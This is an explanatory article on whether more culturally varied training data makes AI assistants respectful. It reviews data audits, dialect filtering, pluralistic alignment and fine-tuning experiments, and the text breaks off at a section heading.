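# Training AI assistants on varied data so that they respect people of different backgrounds

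## The claim that varied training data makes an assistant respectful

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. People in nearly every country use these assistants, but far more of the text comes from some countries, languages and social groups than from others. Developers and researchers often propose to fix this with more varied training data, which they expect will make assistants understand and respect more kinds of people. They usually call this variety "data diversity".

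Part of this claim is almost obviously true, since a model cannot learn a custom that no text describes. The rest depends on what "varied" and "respect" mean, and on several steps between the training data and the assistant's answer.

### Who makes the claim

Projects that build models for one country or region put the claim into practice most directly. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes several, including BharatGen, which the Indian government launched in September 2024. In February 2025 BharatGen released Param 1, a model that covers 19 Indian language varieties. Indic languages make up 25% of its training data, and the article puts their typical share in large mainstream models at about 0.01%. Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, told the magazine that the mainstream models "tend to be less relevant for people in many parts of the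 world". The article says that local models usually represent a culture more accurately, but it reports no test of Param 1 or any other model it names.

Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that no later adjustment can align a model with a culture that is missing from its data. In its post *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere Labs disputes the common assumption that a trained model already contains cultural knowledge that a good prompt will bring out. The research paper behind the post, by Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), traces how explicit cultural content becomes scarcer from the early stages of training to the later ones. This argument makes cultural data necessary, but Cohere Labs does not call them sufficient, and writes that cultural abilities "will not emerge automatically from scaling up data alone".

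*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this claim. WEIRD is a psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists have studied in experiments. Mihalcea and colleagues think AI is similarly narrow. Developers gather most of their data from the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, by their figure 37% of the world's population. They propose changes to the data and also to the people who label it, the tests, the developers themselves and the incentives they work under.

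European Union lawmakers also adopted a version of this idea in the AI Act of 2024. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to use training data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and that take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate. A general chat assistant does not fall under the article merely because many people use it, and the article sets no standard for how respectfully a system answers.

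### What can vary at each stage of training

Training starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from web pages, books and other documents. For each word *w* that follows a stretch of text *c*, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*(*w* | *c*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that word. It then adjusts the model to shrink the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the collection. If several groups of people wrote the collection, the best prediction is a weighted mixture of their habits:

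*p*(*w* | *c*) = Σ *P*(*g* | *c*) · *p*(*w* | *c*, *g*)

Here *P*(*g* | *c*) is the chance that someone from group *g* wrote the text so far. Suppose Kenyan authors wrote 1% of a collection. Kenyan usage then gets a weight of about 1% when nothing in a passage hints at its author, and a much larger weight when the passage mentions Nakuru and the price of a matatu ride. Adding more Kenyan text therefore improves the model's estimate of how Kenyans write. It also changes, usually by very little, what the model produces when the text gives no clue about the writer.

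This is the best reason to expect the claim to hold. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) briefly argue that, because of this training objective, more data from a population "ought to lead to better representation" of it. They present this as a promising direction for research, but also give evidence that the training that usually follows may undo some of the benefit.

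Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. A large multilingual community wrote the Aya Dataset, a public collection of such examples. It includes a request to explain the festival of Baisakh Purnima and the significance of visiting Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace. Other popular collections focus heavily on mathematics, science and code, where requests like this are rare.

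In preference training, people or another model judge which of several answers is best, and the assistant learns to produce the favoured kind. Developers often use these judgments to train a reward model, which then scores new answers automatically. Variety here depends mainly on who the raters are. According to a 2018 report cited by Mihalcea and colleagues, 75% of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were in the United States and 16% were in India. In some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, which Sahu and colleagues examined, an AI model gives the feedback instead. Even a varied panel may have little effect on the assistant, because standard preference training fits the model to an average. Sorensen and colleagues point out that if half the raters like blunt advice and half find it rude, the method treats their disagreement as noise.

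"Varied" can refer to languages, places, topics, authors or raters, and a developer can add one without the others. Translating an American textbook into Wolof adds a language but no new author. A British travel guide to Ghana adds a place, but from a visitor's perspective. Sahu and colleagues note that their location labels record the place a text is about, which may be far from where someone wrote it. Mihalcea and colleagues show why this matters with a story about an 11-year-old Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system offers the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, on the ground that he played a significant role in the country's history. The data includes Romania, but few Romanians would have given a child that answer.

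### What respect can mean

An assistant can respect someone's background in at least six senses, and succeeding in one doesn't guarantee success in the others. Knowing facts about a culture is the easiest to test. Following its norms is a different skill, because norms concern what to do in a situation, such as how to approach strangers, when to refuse a gift, or whom to greet first. For example, a model may pass a quiz on Japanese holidays and still write a clumsy letter to a Japanese host.

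A third sense of "respectful" is voicing a culture's values, and it is the sense with the longest record of measurement. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked representative samples of people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, work, politics and trust. Researchers ask a model the same questions and measure its cultural alignment, which is how closely its answers match those of a country's respondents. High alignment is not always what a user wants. For example, someone who asks for advice on leaving an arranged engagement may have no use for the majority opinion of the country where they live.

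Avoiding stereotypes can conflict with adapting to a culture's norms and values. One test item that Sahu and colleagues reproduce describes two people, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh, arriving at a courthouse, and asks which of them abstains from drugs. The text doesn't include the answer, so a respectful model declines to guess from the names. But much cultural adaptation depends on similar guesses about individuals based on their group. Mihalcea and colleagues come close to making one when they imagine an educational tool that fails in Indian villages because it rewards individual achievement in a "collectivist society". An assistant that acted on that description would serve an ambitious village pupil badly.

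Two further senses are equal quality and personalisation. An assistant that serves everyone equally well has no quality gap, meaning no difference in answer quality between the best-served and worst-served groups of users. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of a Canadian school where a teaching tool works well for English speakers but misunderstands pupils who write in the local French dialect. Personalisation means that the assistant changes an answer because of what it knows or infers about the individual user. Whether equal quality requires different answers depends on the question. A recipe may well change with the cook's religion, but the dose of a painkiller should not.

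### Three ways to handle disagreement

People within one culture also disagree, so a model needs a way to handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, each a different policy for doing so. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) illustrates all three with the question of whether governments should be allowed to moderate public social media content.

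*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. For example, the model's answer about moderation would be that many people reject moderation as a danger to free speech, others accept it to prevent terrorism, and a few think it is necessary against misinformation. If the developer misjudges which answers are reasonable, the result is false balance.

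Under *steerable pluralism*, the model receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and answers faithfully from that perspective. For example, a model steered towards free speech opposes all moderation, while one steered towards security accepts moderation of terrorist content and threats. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes hide differences among the people they represent.

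A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In Sorensen's illustration, it would say yes citing public safety 45% of the time, no citing free speech 32% of the time, and yes citing misinformation 9% of the time. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll. However, the model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and somebody must first decide which population it should match.

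*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism. This classification exposes a weakness in the case for varied data. The pretraining argument is that a model trained on more text from a population will better reproduce its spread of opinion, which is distributional pluralism. But a user who wants help that fits their own circumstances needs a model that can adapt to them, and the extra text can support that but isn't enough to produce it.

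*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to name the group whose judgments they use to measure success: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. It also identifies a largely unused option, in which a model describes the range of reasonable views within one group. A user who asks how Filipino Catholics think about divorce would then hear about their disagreements as well as the official teaching.

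### Six links from data to a better answer

Six conditions must be met for varied data to make an assistant respectful. Suppose a user in London asks an assistant to draft, in Japanese, a short message of condolence to a colleague in Osaka whose father has died. In a Cohere Labs survey, message writing was among the tasks for which users most often wanted better cultural awareness. By custom, writers of Japanese condolence notes avoid words that suggest repetition, such as *kasanegasane* ("repeatedly"), because they hint that the misfortune may return.

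1. **The material is in the data.** Somebody has to have written the rule down, or enough real condolence notes have to be in the collection for the pattern to show. Etiquette that families pass on by word of mouth leaves little text behind.

2. **The model learns it.** A rule that occurs in a handful of documents among billions may make no lasting difference to the model. Sahu and colleagues accordingly describe their counts of cultural content as a measure of opportunities for learning.

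3. **Post-training keeps it.** If raters reward warm, effusive notes in the American manner, the model may carry that manner over into Japanese. Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish bias in what a model knows, which comes mainly from pretraining, from bias that alignment adds afterwards. Sorensen found that current post-training often weakens a model's ability to steer.

4. **The model uses it unprompted.** The user in London has asked for a note and has no idea that some words are unlucky. Everything turns on the default answer, which is what a model says when told nothing about the user or place, or, in this case, nothing about the etiquette. A model that can recite the rule on request and then breaks it in the draft has failed at this point.

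5. **The model judges correctly when it applies.** A common Japanese formula, *go-meifuku*, prays for the happiness of the dead in the next world. Many Buddhist families would find it natural and a Christian family would not. The colleague's surname, a user cue of the weakest sort, does not settle the matter, so the assistant should ask or choose neutral words. It must also notice that the background that counts is the colleague's and not the user's.

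6. **Users are better served.** The note should comfort the colleague and still sound like the person who sent it. Between old friends, a letter that obeys every rule may read as cold. No inspection of the data can detect that; somebody has to ask the people involved.

Small losses add up along such a chain. If each of the six links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53% of the time. The real links are surely not independent, and nobody has measured them all for one model, so the figure only illustrates how a developer could do fairly well at every stage and still disappoint many users.

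The links also need different fixes. Mihalcea and colleagues write that models fail to grasp a culture because they either lack the knowledge or do not recognise when and where to apply it. More Japanese text helps fill a gap in knowledge, but it does much less for a model that can produce both formulas and picks the wrong one.

### Other sources of respectful behaviour

Even if the note comes out well, varied training data may have contributed little, because developers have other ways to make an assistant respectful.

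One way to make an assistant respectful is to write down the desired behaviour and train for it. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, which Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) call model specs in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. OpenAI revised its own on 29 October 2026, and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation. The revision is based on five values, including care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that has learned this rule might ask about the colleague's religion without having seen any additional Japanese text. However,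 OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and a model also needs to know the relevant norms before it can follow them.

The user, or the company that runs the assistant, can also add a line to the prompt asking for Japanese etiquette, and an assistant with web access can look the etiquette up. Sahu and colleagues describe two related research methods. One uses prompts modelled on anthropologists' reasoning to draw out culturally specific answers. The other pushes the model towards a given culture by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal layers while it answers. Neither method changes the model's training data, though steering vectors depend on the data the researchers used to derive them.

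An assistant that stores earlier chats may already have seen the user mention the colleague's Buddhist family. OpenAI's revised spec has several new pages on using context and user history. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them as advice to adapt to what the model has learned about a user without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. Using history this way bears directly on the fifth link, and it can improve an answer without any change to the training data.

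Each explanation implies different results. If the respect comes from a prompt or from memory, it should disappear in a new chat that has neither. If it comes from a written rule, the assistant should improve across many cultures at once, mostly by asking better questions. If it comes from varied training data, the improvement should be largest for the cultures whose texts the developer added, and it should appear even when the user gives no instructions about culture.

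## What the training data contain

The first step, whether the data contain the material at all, is the easiest to check. The largest AI companies keep their training data private, so researchers examine public datasets, which other developers use to train models. In June 2026, Sahu and colleagues released the audit they did for *The Culture Funnel*, which covered 5.6 million items from ten public datasets.

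### How the audit counted culture

Sahu and colleagues used Command A, a Cohere language model, to tag each item for its topic, the place it was about and the kind of culture it involved. For post-training data, it also tagged the task. A separate program identified the language.

Four of the cultural tags cover facts and traditions, shared values, conduct in particular situations, and stereotypes. A fifth, "general culture", covers anything else with a cultural element. For example, a question about a suitable gift for an Egyptian wedding counts as conduct, while an arithmetic question about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counts as general culture. Neither "Tell me about Mount Everest" nor a bare request to talk in Korean counts as cultural.

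| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,010 | 50% |
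| ShareLM | Conversations that users donated | 2.91 million | 24% |

The "funnel" is the drop in the share of cultural content from CulturaX, a collection of web pages in 80 languages, to the post-training datasets Dolci, UltraFeedback and OpenThoughts. Aya and PRISM are much smaller, but their high shares show that post-training data can contain about as large a proportion of cultural content as the web if a developer sets out to include it.

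### How mathematics and code lower the share

Mathematics and code make up about 0.1% of the CulturaX sample, half of Dolci and 93% of OpenThoughts. Only 3% of the mathematics prompts in Dolci and 0.1% of the code prompts have a cultural tag. A developer who adds many mathematics problems to a dataset therefore lowers the share of cultural material, even if none is removed.

Sahu and colleagues worry that this dilution could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one kind of material overwrites what a model learned from another, but they did not measure this effect.

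Topic also explains only part of the drop. Without mathematics and code, Dolci would still be only 21% cultural. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback. The published figures suggest that the mix of topics accounts for roughly 14 to 30 of the 53 percentage points between CulturaX and Dolci, depending on which dataset is adjusted. If each dataset kept its own cultural share within each topic, Dolci would be about 26% cultural with CulturaX's mix of topics, and CulturaX would be about 35% cultural with Dolci's.

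The remaining gap may exist because post-training prompts about history or cooking involve less culture than web pages about those topics. It could also come from how the audit measured the prompts and the pages.

### How well the funnel holds up

The share of cultural data does not fall at every stage of training. UltraFeedback, which is used for preference training, has a larger share than Dolci, which is used for supervised fine-tuning, even though preference training normally comes later. This is probably because only 9% of UltraFeedback is mathematics or code. Without those two subjects, the shares are nearly equal, at 20% and 21%.

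The datasets also come from different makers, and Sahu and colleagues do not trace any one model through the datasets used to train it. Dolci, for example, belongs to the open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's developers took some of Dolci's prompts from real chats and replaced answers by older OpenAI models with answers by GPT-4.1. A different developer could combine CulturaX with Aya and see no drop.

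A more serious problem with comparing CulturaX to the rest is that the texts differ in length. Command A read whole web pages of up to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but only the prompts from post-training data. Longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. If each sentence has a 2% chance of doing so, a page of 50 sentences has a 64% chance of counting as cultural, while a two-sentence prompt has a 4% chance. Length alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table.

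Comparing Dolci's prompts with real users' prompts is fairer than comparing them with web pages. In ShareLM, a collection of donated chats with AI systems, 24% of what users typed is cultural. Dolci has about half that share, a much smaller shortfall than the web comparison suggests. However, the people who donated their chats may not be typical users.

The audit also leaves out the answers, so it misses an important source of cultural content. Sahu and colleagues reasonably argue that a good answer to a cultural prompt will be cultural too, but an answer can also be cultural when the prompt is not. A request for a short story about a family dinner names no country, yet whoever writes the answer has to name the characters, choose the food and decide who speaks first. Thousands of such answers could teach a model which culture to treat as the default.

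Translation requests inflate the count of cultural prompts. The tagging instructions count them as cultural, so 95% of them received a cultural tag, and they make up about 28% of the cultural prompts in the pooled post-training and chat data. One item in Dolci asks for a translation of "final confrontation between the knight and crescent king" into Brazilian Portuguese. The audit records it as general culture from Brazil, though a model would learn little about Brazil from it.

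Human readers did not agree well on what counts as culture either. Three native speakers in each of several languages tagged 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and many researchers treat anything under 0.667 as too weak even for tentative conclusions. The human taggers' scores for culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. They agreed far more on place, scoring 0.85 or more in four of the seven languages or scripts. Command A's agreement with the human majority on culture ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi.

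These scores measure agreement on a choice among seven tags, and people may agree more on the simpler question of whether a prompt is cultural. Random tagging errors also could not explain the gap between 65% and 0.8%. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that popular post-training sets contain few prompts about culture, especially when they consist mainly of mathematics. It does not establish that the share of cultural content in a model's training data falls steadily from one stage to the next.

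### More languages, more places

Developers often add languages to try to widen a model's cultural range. Sahu and colleagues tested this by adding the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of different places kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off.

Both results are partly due to arithmetic. The cultural share is an average, so adding a language changes it only if that language's own share differs from the average so far. Each added language also has less effect as the set grows. For CulturaX, the team sampled about 100,000 pages in English and 10,000 in each other language. If the fiftieth language were 10 points more cultural than the average so far, it would raise that average by less than 0.2 points. The levelling-off therefore isn't evidence that smaller languages have less cultural content.

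Adding text to a dataset can never reduce the number of places it mentions. Amharic text brings in Ethiopia and Eritrea, which English text seldom discusses. But a single page about Eritrea raises the count as much as ten thousand pages would, so a long list of places may include many that a model has hardly any chance to learn about. Translating existing text doesn't lengthen the list, because the translation is about the same places.

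The even sampling of CulturaX makes the web look more balanced than it is. In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, Daniel Mahler reports that English accounts for nearly half of web addresses. Languages of poorer countries have far fewer, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them.

Sampling the same number of pages from each language also affects the ranking of countries. India comes first in CulturaX, and the top 50 includes only one country from South America, one from Africa and one from North America. India has many written languages, each with its own quota of 10,000 pages, while all of Spanish-speaking America shared one quota with Spain. The quotas cannot fully explain India's rank, because India also comes first in Dolci, where the team did not use them. Other evidence suggests that South American material really is scarce. *Building High-Quality Datasets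 for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets by Longpre and colleagues, in which South American data made up less than 0.2% on average.

### One language, several countries

Adding a language to the training data mostly adds coverage of the countries that produce the most text in it. The table shows which places the cultural pages in CulturaX are about, counting only pages with a place tag.

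| Language | Most common places |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13%, Colombia 4% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6%, Iraq 5% |
| German | Germany 63%, Austria 9%, Switzerland 6% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4%, Australia 4% |

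Brazil dominates the cultural text in Portuguese. If someone in Lisbon asks in Portuguese when the school year starts, a model that follows the frequencies in its data will tend to give the Brazilian answer unless the question hints at Portugal.

Whether these figures are unfair depends on the comparison. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal but only 7 times as many pages, so Portugal has more text per person. Spain has more than twice as many pages as Mexico with well under half the population. Among the larger countries where Portuguese is the official language, Angola and Mozambique have the fewest pages per person. Each accounts for less than 1% of the pages, though together they have more than 70 million people. A developer who wanted the data to match populations would add text about Angola, while one who wanted equally good answers for every country might also need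 more about Portugal.

The English text is similarly skewed toward American spelling and vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including spellings in *-ize* and *-ise*, and measured how often each form occurred. In six pretraining collections, the American spelling's share averaged 73% to 87%, depending on the collection, and the American word's share averaged 61% to 75%. In 21 post-training datasets combined, 76% of the matching words were American, and in the data for preference training and safety, 81% were.

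These results are more reliable than the cultural tags because counting spellings doesn't depend on anyone's idea of culture. They only partly fit the funnel, since American forms are about as common in ordinary fine-tuning data as in pretraining text and increase mainly in chats and preference data. However, spelling reveals little about customs or values, and the count cannot separate India, Nigeria and Australia, where British conventions are also standard.

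### Two experiments on cultural data

Sahu and colleagues also tested what a developer could do with the tags. They used Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is much smaller than the leading assistants of 2026. For training data, they took 50,000 English prompts from Dolci and translated them into the 66 other languages that Tiny Aya covers. The resulting set had 3.1 million items, 15% of which had a cultural tag.

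In the first experiment, the researchers further trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished assistant, on the cultural items alone. In the second, they started from the base model, which had not been post-trained, and trained one copy on the full set and another on the same set with labels.

The labels gave each item's topic, task, place, language and kind of culture. They appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. For half of the items, the researchers removed all the labels from the prompt, so the model had to learn to write them itself. A model trained this way can begin a reply by classifying the request, for instance as a question about conduct in Korea, before answering it.

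| Test | Cultural items only | Full set, without and with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 → 71.0 (+0.2) | 65.4 → 73.4 (+8.0) |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 → 67.0 (0.0) | 41.3 → 47.3 (+6.0) |
| Everyday cultural knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8 → 32.0 (−0.8) | 30.0 → 29.0 (−1.0) |
| Academic knowledge (GlobalMMLU-Lite) | 53.5 → 51.9 (−1.6) | 44.9 → 47.2 (+2.3) |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 → 55.1 (−5.0) | 55.1 → 55.1 (0.0) |

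Training on the cultural items alone lowered the model's mathematics score by 5 points and brought almost no gains. Labelling the items, without otherwise changing them, raised the scores on norms and stereotypes. In their summary for general readers, Sahu and colleagues list the gains from labelling but not the 1-point loss on everyday knowledge. That loss makes sense, because a label can help a model retrieve a fact it has already learned but cannot supply one that it has never seen.

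The two experiments had different starting points, so comparing them does not establish that labels matter more than quantity. Tiny Aya Global already scored 70.8 on norms and had less room to improve than the unlabelled model, which started at 65.4. Neither experiment added text by new authors. The first raised the proportion of cultural items by discarding the others, and most of the material in both was translated from English prompts. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier teams had better results with data that people had collected specifically for its cultural content. The experiments are therefore evidence against filtering an ordinary dataset for culture, but not against gathering more varied material.

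The benefit of labelling also depends on how the model answers. The 8-point gain comes from multilingual tests in which the model answered immediately. When the models reasoned step by step first, the model with labels scored 3.9 points lower than the one without. Perhaps writing the labels serves as brief reasoning, which adds nothing when the model reasons anyway. Sahu and colleagues did not test that explanation or separate the effect of cultural labels from that of topic and task labels. They also ran each test only once, so a difference of 0.2 or even 1 point may be due to chance.

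Another comparison gives reason for caution about the norms test. A model trained only on the original English prompts scored 48.2 on the test in English, while a model trained on the translated set, without labels, scored 72.6. Translation added hardly any new cultural content, so most of that 24-point difference must have another cause, such as better handling of the test's format. An 8-point gain on the same test could have a similar cause.

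A method can also improve the average score and leave the people with the worst service further behind. On norms, labels raised the score for every region, by 5.1 points for Africa and up to 11.4 for Asia-Pacific. Africa already had the lowest score, and the gap between the best and worst regions grew from 10.8 to 13.0 points. On everyday knowledge, the score for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic fell from 10.4% to 7.7%, while the score for questions about the United States in English stayed near 60%.

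### Labels from the start of training

Labels can also be added to pretraining data. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same news articles. For one model in each pair, they put the web address, country and continent at the top of every article. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country separately from the question. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer for each of two countries.

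The 3-billion-parameter model passed 21.4% of the time when trained without labels and 24.1% when trained with them. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. Labels helped, but the larger size helped much more. The questions also had to include the country when the models answered, because otherwise they were identical for both countries and the models could not give different answers.

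Together with the Tiny Aya results, this suggests that labels help a model choose among facts it already has. That addresses the fifth link in the chain, judging when a custom applies, but not the first. An assistant would also need a way to determine the country, since users seldom state it.

### How filters remove dialect

Some varied text on the web never reaches the model because developers filter what they collect. They remove pages that look like spam or abuse, or that seem to be in the wrong language, often with a small program that compares each page with a sample of "good" writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which filters built on Wikipedia and similar sources favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

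The best evidence on a single dialect comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which searched 12 public pretraining collections for African American Language. Many Black Americans speak this variety of English, which has its own rules, such as using *be* to mark a habit in "He be driving". An automatic classifier found the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. It was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the paper's baseline, which keeps only highly educational pages.

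Even these figures are probably too high. When three native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out, they found the dialect in fewer than half. Where the classifier was most confident, they found it in only 23%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was built from Twitter posts, so it may also have missed genuine examples in other kinds of writing.

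The remaining text is often a poor sample of how people speak. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, the readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some of these texts looked machine-generated, and others were companies' social media posts. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance, so that figure is unreliable.

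Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13, including filters for toxicity and for identifying English, were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in the mainstream English of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, so a Wikipedia standard does not always disadvantage the dialect.

In C4, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the classifier had marked as African American Language. Some of this was intended, since the list removed many offensive texts and stereotypes. But it also removed many sentences that omit *is* or *are*, as in "he running", which were the most common feature of the dialect before filtering and far less common afterwards.

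Less strict filters would solve only part of the problem. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Someone would have to collect them, with the speakers' consent. Including more dialect in the data also wouldn't mean that an assistant should write in it. A user may want the assistant to understand the dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

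Filters affect groups unevenly, and the differences don't simply follow the divide between rich and poor countries. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who had made them, then ran ten filters on the sites. One set of rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% of those from Eastern Asia. It removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers', probably because the designers' sites relied on pictures. Subject and format mattered more than region for that filter, but programs that identify English could also discard English pages from countries where it isn't the main language.

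### From data to behaviour

The amount of training data about a culture predicts some of what a model writes about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had the open model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures might eat or wear. They searched the model's pretraining data for the source of each answer, and traced 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes to strong associations with the culture in the data. Cultures mentioned more often had more such answers, and some rarely mentioned cultures had none.

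The other answers are harder to predict from a count. Some were items that the model mentioned for nearly everyone, such as T-shirts. Others came from a different culture, as when the model described a Korean neighbour wearing a kimono. The data included Korea, but a stronger association with Japan displaced the answer the model might otherwise have given. These results come from one small model from 2024. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes, but an audit could not show whether they do.

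The datasets also differ greatly in size, which percentages don't show. CulturaX has 7.18 billion pages and Dolci 2.15 million prompts, so 5% of CulturaX is more than 150 times the size of Dolci. A low cultural share in Dolci is therefore weak evidence that a model ends up knowing less about the world. The low share may instead affect which knowledge the model uses without being asked. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of its earlier knowledge post-training overwrites.

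Their labelling experiment shows the limits of an audit most directly. The two models learned from the same 3.1 million items, so their data would look identical in a count of languages, places or cultural prompts. Yet their scores on the norms test differed by 8 points, and the lower-scoring model came out ahead when both reasoned before answering.

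## Experiments that train models on text from more cultures

To find out how cultural text changes a model's answers, researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on material about one or more cultures, then give the tuned and untuned copies the same test. The copies started out identical, so any difference beyond chance comes from the tuning.

This design does not show which feature of the material mattered. For example, tuning on survey questions teaches a model their format as well as the opinions in the answers. A better experiment also tunes another copy of the model on an equal amount of unrelated text and gives the untuned model a one-line instruction to answer for the culture in question. If the instruction works as well as the tuning, the model already had the knowledge and only needed to be prompted to use it.

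CultureLLM (2024) is an early example of such tuning. Its developers started with 50 World Values Survey questions and a culture's answers to them, then had a stronger model write more examples with the same meaning, according to *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Several later projects also built their training data around this survey and measured success by how closely the tuned model's answers matched real people's.

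### Closer to the survey, but more alike

A model can score well on that measure and still give nearly everyone the same answer. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested for this in six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants of 2026.

The test used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia, China and New Zealand. For each country, Zhang and colleagues took 80 respondents and 31 questions, each worded in three ways. A prompt told the model to answer as a person of the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers trained the models on a separate set of 24,324 answers to questions on the same topics, from 20 respondents per country. They also trained a second version of each model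 without the answers from the United States and Australia.

They scored the similarity of two answers, *a* and *b*, with a measure called soft accuracy. If a question's options form a scale of *n* steps, then

SA(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*n* − 1)

On a four-step scale of trust, neighbouring answers have an SA of 2/3. For other questions, SA is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

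Alignment and response diversity are both averages of this measure. Let *M*(*q*, *p*) be the model's answer to question *q* when it plays person *p*, and *H*(*q*, *p*) the real person's answer:

Alignment = average of SA(*M*(*q*, *p*), *H*(*q*, *p*)) over all questions and people

Diversity = average of 1 − SA(*M*(*q*, *p*), *M*(*q*, *r*)) over all questions and all pairs *p* and *r* from different countries

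Zhang and colleagues multiply both by 100. Tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The table shows how diversity changed in the versions trained on all 14 countries, and how often each model chose the most common human answer.

| Model | Response diversity | Most common answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% |
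| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50% |

Leaving out the American and Australian answers did not prevent the drop. Diversity in those versions ranged from 10.6 to 0.5, and the model that scored 0.5 gave almost the same answers for every country.

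### How much of the flattening comes from the scoring

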